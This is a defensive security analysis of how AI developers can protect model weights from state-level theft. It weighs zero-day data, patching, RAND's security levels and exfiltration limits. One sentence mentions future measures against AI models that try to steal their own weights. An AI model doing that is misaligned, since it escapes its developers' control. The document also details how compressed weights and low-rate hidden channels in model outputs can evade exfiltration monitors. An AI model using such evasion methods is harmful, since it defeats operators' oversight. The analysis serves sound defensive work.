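| Reported flaw without a full patch | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Individual zero-day that the attacker finds | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |

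Amateurs and lone professionals (OC1 and OC2) do much better with known flaws than with zero-days, so patching removes their best method of attack. For the strongest criminal groups (OC3), attacks using known flaws and zero-days get the same score, so the limits of exploitation-based ranking begin to matter even before an operator faces a state.

These percentages estimate the chance that an attack directly helps the attacker reach the weights, even if stealing them would take several more steps. The estimates assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic protections (SL1). They include the chance that the flaw exists on the victim's systems and that the attacker is willing to use it. A company that patches within days should face a lower chance than the table's first row gives, but patching would barely change the zero-day rows.

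In the table, a reported flaw without a full patch scores lower for OC3 and OC4 than an individual zero-day, even though the attacker has less to discover. This is probably because such a flaw has to exist in the victim's software at the right moment, while an attacker can search for zero-days in whatever the victim runs.

The scores summarise expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including six government security specialists and 14 senior staff of leading AI companies. Experts proposed scores, commented on RAND's drafts and then debated them at workshops, though most gave feedback on fewer than half of the attacks. Some offered ranges or comments instead of numbers, so each score is a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average. When documented cases showed that a class of attacker could carry out an attack, RAND rejected claims that it could not.

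The experts mostly agreed about digital attacks but disagreed about direct access to zero-days at scale. They also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 attackers than about weaker ones, so the estimates are least certain for the attackers most relevant to this section.

RAND gives reasons to think its scores are too low. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scores also describe what was feasible in 2024, before AI models could write exploits as well as they do now, so the figures for amateurs may be out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework in 2026 to cover the techniques behind AI models, but did not replace its protection levels for weights.

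### Google's count of zero-days

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days among the flaws disclosed in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They define a zero-day as a flaw that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available, so the count excludes flaws that researchers reported before any attack.

Of the 90 zero-days, 43 affected products that businesses use, and 21 of those were in security and networking products. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state espionage groups were in security products or in edge devices, such as firewalls and routers, that connect a company to the internet. An attacker could take over the firewall in front of an AI company's gateway and inference servers even if the company has updated those servers.

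Google also found attackers exploiting flaws in the software that controls GPUs, but in Android phones instead of data centres.

Groups linked to China used at least 10 of the zero-days, twice as many as in 2024. Financially motivated groups used nine. Commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware and the exploits that install it, accounted for more of the zero-days than state espionage groups did. A customer with few skilled hackers can therefore buy an attack that takes specialists to develop.

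The figures for each group are minimums because, according to SecurityWeek's *Google*, researchers had attributed fewer than half of the 90 vulnerabilities to any attacker.

### Flaws exploited by the day of CVE publication

VulnCheck uses a broader measure, the share of exploited flaws that attackers had exploited on or before the day the CVE was published. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) identified 884 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025, and 256 of them (28.96%) met that criterion. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a lower share for the first half of 2026, 116 of 495 flaws (23.43%).

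Cases of early attack fell only slightly, from an average of 128 per half-year in the previous year to 116 in six months. Much of the fall in their share came from a rise in flaws that attackers began exploiting after publication, from an average of 314 per half-year to 379.

The "nearly 30%" in the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) is a share of exploited flaws, not of all flaws. The 256 flaws attacked before disclosure equal about 0.5% of the roughly 48,000 CVEs published in 2025.

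They are not all zero-days either. Garrity told the magazine that some vendors had published an advisory before the attacks began and the CVE came later. In those cases, defenders could have read about the flaw, and perhaps installed a patch, before anyone exploited it. LMDeploy's first advisory also came out before its CVE.

VulnCheck also affects the percentage by issuing CVEs itself. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2025* (2025) reports that the company issued more than 32 CVEs after checking another organisation's records for attacks on flaws that had no identifier. Every such flaw counts as exploited before its CVE, even if the weakness was old and widely known. VulnCheck published 81 of the 884 CVEs for 2025. If all 81 were among the 256, leaving them out would reduce the share to 175 of 803, or about 22%.

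Mosk found much higher shares, from 41% to 57%, because he studied only flaws published since January 2024. Garrity's totals include older flaws that attackers first exploited years after publication, which lowers the percentage.

In all these cases, an operator who waited for a CVE would have reacted after the first attack, whether or not the flaw was strictly a zero-day.

### How undetected attacks distort the figures

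Google and VulnCheck can count only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed. Every zero-day in Google's 2025 total now has a patch, so the total leaves out any flaw that attackers used that year and have kept secret.

Past totals change as more evidence appears. Stone and Sadowski (2024), in *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*, counted 97 zero-days exploited in 2023, but Google's current figure is 100. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) reports the first count for 2024, which has since risen from 75 to 78. Stone and Sadowski also gave a total of 106 for 2021, but Google now calls 2023's 100 the record, so it must have lowered the 2021 figure or counted it differently.

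Unrecorded attacks are unlikely to be a random sample. Criminals who demand ransoms reveal themselves, and those who attack thousands of machines soon hit one that a researcher is watching. Spies attack fewer targets and try to stay hidden. They also favour edge devices, most of which cannot run the security software that detects intrusions on ordinary computers. Charrier and colleagues say their count of 14 zero-days in edge devices is probably too low for this reason. State attacks are therefore likely to make up a larger share of real attacks than of recorded ones.

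Trends are just as hard to interpret. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025. VulnCheck (2026) reports that the number of new vulnerabilities linked to state-sponsored groups fell by 13% in 2025. Either change could come from fewer attacks, better concealment or slower attribution. Google gives both stronger browsers and better concealment by attackers as explanations for a fall in browser zero-days.

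### How long a zero-day stays secret

A state gets more use out of a zero-day the longer it stays secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) is a RAND study of the subject. RAND's 2024 report cites it for the statement that most advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and patient intruders such as state groups, remain undiscovered for years.

A zero-day's lifetime depends partly on rediscovery, which occurs when someone else finds the same flaw. If the chance of rediscovery is r each year and never changes, the chance that the flaw is still secret after n years is:

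(1 − r)^n

If 10% of a state's remaining secret zero-days stopped being secret each year, an invented rate, 59% would still be secret after five years. At 30% a year, only 17% would be. AI tools that find flaws for defenders could raise the rate, though a state could use similar tools to replace the flaws it loses.

Rediscovery protects only operators who install the resulting patch, and an exploitation-based ranking may give that patch low priority. Suppose a state has secretly exploited a flaw in a container runtime for three years before a researcher finds it and the vendor publishes a CVE. The state's attacks were never publicly reported, so KEV does not list the flaw and EPSS may score it near zero. Operators who follow the ranking would leave the flaw unpatched, and the state could keep exploiting it.

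### The argument that states mostly use known flaws

One view is that states usually exploit known flaws, so exploitation-based ranking still protects against them. Official advice is consistent with this. CISA's *Iranian Government-Sponsored Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against Global Government and Commercial Networks*, a 2022 advisory by US and UK agencies on the Iranian espionage group MuddyWater, recommends that organisations patch known exploited vulnerabilities first. This recommendation shows what the agencies thought would help, but not how often the group used such flaws.

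A later advisory from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand gives mixed support. *NCSC and partner agencies publish top 15 common vulnerabilities for 2023* (New Zealand's NCSC, 2024) reports that most of the flaws attackers exploited most often in 2023 began as zero-days, compared with fewer than half in 2022. But *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the advisory's finding that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure.

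The two findings are compatible because a flaw that begins as a zero-day still works on unpatched systems after disclosure. *Whakataunga 5 Judgement 5*, from New Zealand's NCSC, makes this point and adds that late patching contributed to a significant proportion of the high-impact incidents the NCSC recorded over five years. Prompt patching could have protected many of the later victims, though not those attacked before a patch existed.

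The advisory has two weaknesses as evidence about states. It covers malicious attackers in general, including criminals. It also examines only the most frequently exploited flaws, which would exclude a zero-day that a state used against three companies.

VulnCheck's figures from mid-2025 are weak evidence that state-level attackers reuse old flaws. Of 181 CVEs that VulnCheck linked to known attackers, 147 (81%) had evidence of exploitation from before 2025. Reuse could explain this, but VulnCheck's explanation is that researchers often identify the attacker long after the first evidence of an attack. The attackers also include groups that do not work for a state.

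Google provides better evidence of states using known flaws. Charrier and colleagues report that groups linked to China appear to be sharing exploits with each other more quickly, and that several groups now exploit a flaw soon after its disclosure. An operator that patches quickly would avoid some of those attacks.

### MuddyWater's use of a Langflow flaw

MuddyWater reportedly exploited CVE-2025-34291, a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows. The flaw let a malicious web page use a logged-in person's session to run code on the Langflow server. The security company Obsidian Security described it in December 2025 and warned that an attacker could also steal the access keys stored there.

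The research group Ctrl-Alt-Intel published *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026) on 4 March 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), this analysis found that MuddyWater had used the flaw to enter its targets' networks. CISA added the flaw to KEV on 21 May, 78 days after the report, and gave federal agencies until 4 June to fix it.

The case supports patching known flaws, but it also shows the risk of waiting for a KEV listing. An operator who fixed Langflow soon after Obsidian's report would probably have blocked this route, while one who relied on CISA's list would have had no alert for more than five months. thrunt's *Langflow Origin Validation Error Vulnerability* (2026) gives an EPSS score of 0.327 on 8 June, well above the threshold of 0.088. That score postdates the KEV listing, so it does not show whether EPSS exceeded the threshold earlier.

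EPSS did give a useful warning about another flaw in what may be the same campaign. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's test, the EPSS score for CVE-2025-68613, a flaw in the workflow automation tool n8n, rose sharply before CISA listed it. *Extensive MuddyWater-Like Attack Campaign Against Middle Eastern Critical Infrastructure Detailed* summarises an Oasis Security analysis of attackers whose methods resembled MuddyWater's. They scanned more than 12,000 systems on the internet, then broke into selected organisations using five recently disclosed flaws, including the n8n and Langflow flaws.

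MuddyWater may not be typical of the state-level attackers most likely to target model weights. SecuriTricks' *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026), a summary of Ctrl-Alt-Intel's analysis, describes a group that quickly adopts public exploits and makes mistakes in hiding its own systems. Researchers could study the group because it had left those systems exposed. A more careful group would be harder to study and might exploit quite different flaws.

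Even known flaws that attackers are exploiting can be missing from CISA's catalogue, according to VulnCheck's data. In the first half of 2026, Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products. VulnCheck saw attackers use two other Langflow flaws, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027, against vulnerable machines it runs to detect attacks. Neither flaw was in CISA's catalogue when Garrity wrote.

### The argument that a state would use zero-days to steal weights

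The opposing view is that general statistics reveal little about a state's highest-priority operations. Each use of a zero-day gives defenders a chance to discover it, so a state has reason to save its best ones for targets that justify the risk. According to the five-country advisory, zero-days let attackers pursue higher-priority targets. Model weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce could easily be among those targets.

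Cost is unlikely to stop such an operation. RAND gives $500,000 as an example of a possible estimate for the cost of a Chrome exploit. That is 5% of the maximum OC4 budget and 0.05% of the maximum OC5 budget. RAND warns that such estimates overstate the cost to a state that already has the exploit, because using it again costs little.

States may also steal material that helps them find more zero-days. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign, which Google links to China, that used BRICKSTORM malware. The attackers took intellectual property from technology companies, potentially including source code, which could help them find new flaws in those companies' products. An AI company could then be attacked through its supplier's firewall even if it had made no mistakes.

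This view lacks direct evidence. None of the publicly known attacks on inference servers has been shown to involve stolen weights, let alone a state using a zero-day to steal them. Because states conceal their best operations, the lack of public cases is weak evidence either way.

A state may not need a software flaw. RAND puts the chance that social engineering or exposed credentials would help an OC4 or OC5 operation at over 80%, the same estimate it gives for unpatched flaws. An attacker who can trick an employee into approving a login may do that rather than use up a zero-day.

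Each view can be right about a different kind of operation. A state group that searches thousands of systems for a way in can skip any that are fully patched. A team with orders to steal a particular company's weights can't switch targets, so it will try a zero-day or another method when exploiting known flaws fails.

### How much risk remains after patching

A simple calculation shows why the choice of attacker matters so much. Suppose that an attacker can steal the weights through either a known flaw or a zero-day, and that the two routes succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

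Total risk = 1 − (1 − known-flaw risk) × (1 − zero-day risk)

In this invented example, patching lowers the known-flaw risk over a year from 0.30 to 0.03. With a zero-day risk of 0.40, the total risk falls from 1 − 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.58 to 1 − 0.97 × 0.60 = 0.418.

| Zero-day risk | Total before patching | Total after patching | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.307 | 0.040 | 87% |
| 0.40 | 0.580 | 0.418 | 28% |
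| 0.80 | 0.860 | 0.806 | 6% |

The same patches remove most of the risk from an attacker who rarely has a working zero-day, but only about a quarter of the total risk when the zero-day risk is 0.40. Even perfect patching cannot bring the total risk below the zero-day risk.

The zero-day risk in this formula has to mean the chance that a zero-day attack succeeds if the attacker tries one. An estimate based on how often attackers have used zero-days would be too low, because many didn't need one while known flaws still worked. An operator who patches well may see more zero-day attacks as a result.

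The two routes are unlikely to be fully independent, since poor monitoring, for example, would help an attacker on either one. With a zero-day risk of 0.40, the total risk before patching could be anywhere from 0.40, if the known flaws work only when the zero-day would also have worked, to 0.70, if the two would never both work. The benefit of patching is therefore uncertain, but the remaining risk must lie between 0.40 and 0.43.

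Patching can also reduce the zero-day risk, because an attacker often needs to chain several flaws together. Google saw attackers combine a zero-day in a phone's GPU software with two flaws whose CVE numbers date from 2023 and 2024. If patches for those two were available at the time, installing them would have stopped the attack. On a model-serving system, an attacker might use a zero-day to take over the inference server and then a known flaw to escape its container. If a quarter of the zero-day risk depends on such known flaws, fixing them lowers that risk from 0.40 to 0.30 and the total risk from 0.418 to 0.321.

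After that, patching achieves little against a state. In the original example with a zero-day risk of 0.40, removing the last 0.03 of known-flaw risk would lower the total only from 0.418 to 0.40, while halving the zero-day risk would lower it to 0.224. Against an attacker with a zero-day risk of 0.01, patching is the better choice. Removing the last known flaws would lower the total from 0.040 to 0.01, while halving the zero-day risk would lower it only to 0.035.

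## Protecting weights when the vulnerability is unknown

An operator can reduce the risk from zero-days without knowing where they are by exposing less code to attackers, keeping the weights away from the riskiest code, and limiting how much data can leave the system. These measures matter most when patching has already removed most of the risk from known flaws. All of them can fail, and the strongest are hard to use while serving a model to the public.

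### Fewer interfaces and isolated parsers

Attackers cannot exploit code that an operator has removed. RAND recommends that any software with access to the weights offer only simple functions and use as little outside code as possible. A public service could accept only text and return only the model's answer. An operator who had turned off video input in vLLM would have been safe from the FFmpeg flaw before anyone knew about it.

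Under this measure, customers lose images and video, and researchers lose many debugging and interpretability tools, which need full access to the weights. The measure fails if the remaining functions are too flexible. RAND gives the example of code that reads a single weight by its position. Running it once reveals almost nothing, but an attacker can run it for every weight in the model.

A company that needs image or video input can decode the files on a separate machine that holds no weights or cloud credentials. An attacker who exploits the decoder then controls a machine with little worth stealing. This setup requires extra machines, adds some delay, and forces the company to move decoded video, which is much larger than the original file, across its network.

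A container is a weaker barrier, because one kernel flaw can let an attacker out. Even if the decoder runs on a separate machine, the inference server has to read its messages. If the server reads them with pickle, as the servers affected by ShadowMQ did, an attacker can send it malicious code.

### Separate hosts and confidential computing

RAND also recommends keeping weights and their encryption keys on dedicated machines. For stronger protection, it recommends keeping them on a physically separate server or in a separate data centre, with a few tightly managed connections to the outside. An attacker who takes over an office laptop or an internal dashboard still has to get through one of those connections.

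RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot provide this separation, so an operator may need a specialised provider or its own facility. The separation does not protect the weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere, such as on a research server.

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that it would be a major improvement, although it was not yet ready for production. Under RAND's conditions, the hardware must resist physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights must stay inside the protected environment, and only audited, signed code may run there. That code must output nothing except the model's responses.

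These conditions do not rule out a zero-day in the inference server. A signature proves that approved code is running, but that code can contain an unknown flaw, and an attacker who exploits it may gain access to the decrypted weights. Signing also slows repairs, since each patch needs an audit and a new signature.

The hardware still had gaps in 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on a protected environment in the CPU to isolate memory and verify code, and that commercial designs do not try to stop physical attacks. They also warn of composition attacks, in which a compromised host runs a series of individually approved operations that together leak the weights.

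### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are large, so an operator can slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. Copying one terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but about nine days at 10 megabits a second.

Compressing the weights can considerably shorten the nine days that might otherwise be enough time to notice a theft. Ordinary compression has to leave a model fast enough to run, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* reports that this approach shrank a 1.5-billion-parameter model about 16-fold and lost only 1.6% in accuracy on a standard knowledge test. The repair used about 0.01% as much data as the original training.

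The paper gives a compression range of 16 to 100 times. The evidence for the upper end is weaker because it comes from how closely the compressed weights of larger models matched the originals, not from tests of how well those models worked afterwards. The table applies both figures to a one-terabyte model. The last two limits are RAND's examples.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full size | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
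|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 14 hours | 2 hours |
| 5% of the model's size a year | 20 years | 15 months | 10 weeks |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 18 years | 3 years |

RAND anticipated part of this problem. It advises operators to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they appear, partly because a thief might need only some of them. But a limit that allows for a tenfold reduction is still too loose if thieves can shrink the weights by a factor of 16 or more.

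An attacker can weaken a limit in the same way by using several channels. Ten connections of 10 megabits a second would carry the full terabyte in about 22 hours, so the limit has to apply to their total. In RAND's example for researchers, up to 50 accounts can each take out one gigabyte a month. One account would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, but an attacker who controlled all 50 could remove a copy compressed to a sixteenth of its size in about five weeks.

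A strict limit also restricts the service. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5% a year is 50 gigabytes, or about 137 megabytes a day. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes that an average user generates ten pages of text a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. The limit would allow about 4,600 such users for each protected setup, and far fewer if they wanted images. This helps explain why some of RAND's experts considered rate limits highly effective and compatible with normal use, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm normal use.

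### Detecting a slow theft

A thief can also hide data inside normal answers and collect it through ordinary customer accounts. If the defender has the same chance p of noticing the theft each day, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability:

(1 − p)^T

Suppose a theft takes 160 days and the defender has a 2% chance of noticing it each day. The thief would succeed about 4% of the time. Compressing the weights by a factor of 16 would shorten the theft to ten days and raise the chance of success to 82%.

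The formula assumes that the daily chance of detection does not depend on the amount sent, and slow theft looks unwise only because of this assumption. A thief who sends less each day may be harder to notice. If the daily chance of detection fell to 0.1%, even the 160-day theft would succeed 85% of the time.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends a one-in-one-out rule, under which every message leaving the inference server must match an incoming request. This prevents a compromised server from sending data on its own. The attacker can still send requests from fake accounts, so the paper also recommends checking customers' identities and monitoring the traffic.

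Inference verification uses a separate system to test whether answers are consistent with what the model should have produced, since hiding data in an answer changes some of its tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a version that can run after every response while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. In tests on four models, it quickly caught every simulated attacker who did not know the random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. Some attackers who knew the seed escaped detection for 250 responses by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token.

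At 0.03 bits a token, a thief collecting a billion tokens a day would need about 46 years to steal a one-terabyte model compressed 16 times. But stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 34 in each of 250 responses. With the key, an attacker who had already copied the encrypted weights from the store could decrypt them. The paper warns that such slow leaks can still expose small secrets, so it is safer to keep keys in hardware that the inference server cannot read.

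Defenders can also look for the intruder rather than the stolen data. RAND recommends regularly comparing software on sensitive machines with a clean reference copy, which can reveal changes regardless of which flaw the attacker used. It also suggests planting fake copies of the weights that trigger an alert when someone opens them, although many of its experts considered such honeypots ineffective. Both methods require staff to investigate alerts, and both can miss an intruder who changes no files and already knows where the real weights are.

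### RAND's five security levels

RAND combines these measures into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. The table lists the measures most relevant to software exploitation.

| Level | Time to update production systems | Main additions | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | Commercial firewall and antivirus software | None required |
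| SL2 | 21 days | Outside penetration tests, rewards for reporting flaws | None required |
| SL3 | 7 days for critical updates | Restricted interfaces to the weights, frequent checks for intruders | 2 |
| SL4 | No shorter deadline | Physically separate weights, hardware limits on output, confidential computing | 4 |
| SL5 | No shorter deadline | Fully isolated network or specialised tamper-proof hardware, a team that searches for zero-days | 8 |

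RAND's patching deadlines stop getting shorter at SL3, where it begins to assume that attackers may have zero-days. From that level on, RAND mostly adds barriers. The seven-day deadline now looks long, since CISA allows three days for the most urgent flaws and someone attacked an LMDeploy decoy within four days of the first advisory.

A security layer is independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed. If an attacker has an 80% chance of defeating any one layer, the chance of defeating all of them is 64% with two layers, 41% with four and 17% with eight. This calculation works only if the layers share no weakness. A single kernel flaw could defeat two containers on the same host, so they are not independent layers.

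Even at SL5, RAND's data limit allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network, enough to remove a one-terabyte model compressed 16-fold in about five weeks. RAND therefore also requires that several people approve each transfer and that the storage devices used be far too small to hold the full weights.

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

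### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their preliminary draft standard, dated March 2026, is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps the original controls, fills in the values that NIST leaves open and adds guidance. For example, NIST's control on authorised software requires an organisation to block every program it has not approved. The draft applies this control to "Weight Enclaves", the isolated areas where systems can access the weights, and bans interactive coding there.

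Several of the requirements would limit the damage from a zero-day:

- The whole SL5 network has no external connections, so an attacker cannot reach a flaw in it directly from the internet.
- GPUs and other AI chips in an enclave run only signed code and can block the host computer from reading their memory.
- Hardware caps the data leaving each enclave, even if nobody notices the theft.
- Links between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic.

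The last requirement matters because state espionage groups often use zero-days in security and edge devices.

The draft sets no patch deadlines and has no entry for NIST's controls on repairing flaws (SI-2) or scanning for them (RA-5). Patching is still expected, because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare and assumes that organisations will also apply most controls from existing high-security standards. Its other rules would slow patching, since all code must be tested and signed before it enters an enclave, and data from outside must wait in a separate area for screening.

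Thiergart and colleagues do not yet say how much data may leave an enclave, although the protection against theft depends heavily on that limit. In later versions, they plan to map the requirements to the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which incorporates FedRAMP's strictest baseline, and to add measures against AI models that try to steal their own weights. It is also uncertain whether suitable AI chips will be available in time.

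The largest limitation for a company that sells access to its model is that the SL5 network supports training and internal use but contains no publicly accessible systems. Thiergart and colleagues designed it mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research and would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. RAND's proposal for public services at SL5 depends on tamper-proof hardware that can run a model but cannot output its weights. RAND knew of no such hardware in 2024.

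### Which attackers developers say they can stop

The public commitments of AI developers in 2025 fell well short of SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reviewed the policies of two companies. Google DeepMind planned SL2 protection for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Under RAND's definitions, SL2 does not cover attacks by crime syndicates, insiders or states. According to Nevo, OpenAI's policy did not commit it to any concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

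Nevo was the lead author of RAND's 2024 report and was arguing for a government programme, so he had reason to stress the gap. A company's actual security may also be better than its commitment requires. Developers revise these policies, so anyone relying on one should check which attackers the current version names.

Less formal evidence from the same year is slightly more encouraging. In a talk, *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight* (2025), Thiergart gave her own estimate that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. She added that some companies were much further behind. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that Anthropic limits outgoing data, but one measure does not show that a company has reached any given level. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft,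 though according to the draft, being listed as a contributor does not imply endorsement.

None of this evidence shows a developer promising to withstand a state's top-priority operation, so customers and governments should not assume that a publicly sold model is protected against one.

### Whether SL5 is realistic

Critics object that a state willing to spend $1 billion over several years will eventually find a way in, whether through software, suppliers or staff. The weights are also useful only when they are running, so companies can't simply lock them away. If the full measures prove too inconvenient, companies may adopt weaker ones and still call them SL5.

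The other main objection is the burden on commercial work. Thiergart acknowledged in her talk that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, that strictly compartmentalising information would make research much less productive, and that few engineers would agree to move to remote data centres. The draft standard also confines each enclave to one site and requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

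Proponents reply that companies can prepare for SL5 now without operating under it. Nevo argues that developing the tools early would not in itself slow AI progress and would let companies or the government use them once a model becomes important to national security. He proposes starting with small facilities that run models but do not train them, since full-scale ones would cost tens of billions of dollars. The Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

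This reply answers the complaint about present costs well, because buildings and chips take years to prepare. It is less convincing about the period after the switch, when the restrictions on research and public access would take effect. Six months is also a long time if a company discovers only after training that its model needs the protection. In her talk, Thiergart left open whether a company could keep serving a model at SL5.

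A determined state might still succeed, but that is not a reason to reject the individual measures. Thiergart argued that even incomplete protection would make attacks much more expensive. A company can also isolate its parsers and cap outgoing data without building an SL5 facility.

### What vulnerability ranking still does

In a well-isolated system, ranking helps decide which emergency fixes come first. Flaws in the barriers themselves are the first to consider. These barriers include the device that limits outgoing data, the server that releases encryption keys and the software that checks signatures. A flaw in one of them may have a low EPSS score, but it can disable a protection meant to work against every attack.

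The urgency of a repair also depends on how many layers of defence remain. Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of defeating each independent layer. With two layers, the attacker has a 16% chance of defeating both, and a public exploit that defeats one of them raises this to 40%. With four layers, the same exploit raises the chance of defeating all of them from 2.6% to 6.4%. An operator with two layers therefore has a much stronger reason to interrupt its service for the repair than an operator with four.

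KEV and EPSS are still useful for ordering the remaining repairs, and the order matters more when each patch has to wait for testing and a signature.

Ranking can also guide the search for earlier break-ins, since patching a flaw does not reveal whether attackers have already used it. CISA's directive requires forensic triage for some KEV flaws, but an operator that holds valuable weights has reason to check for past exploitation of any newly disclosed flaw that gives attackers a short path to them, whether or not KEV lists it. The search should cover the whole period since the operator installed the vulnerable version, including the time before disclosure.

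Records of outgoing data can narrow estimates of the damage. Suppose a flaw was open for three months on a system with a one-terabyte model and a hardware limit of 50 gigabytes of outgoing data a year. If that allowance was spread evenly over the year, at most 12.5 gigabytes could have left through the network, and an attacker would have had to compress the weights 80 times to take a complete copy. Full theft would therefore be unlikely, unless the attacker had also bypassed the limit or found another copy of the weights.
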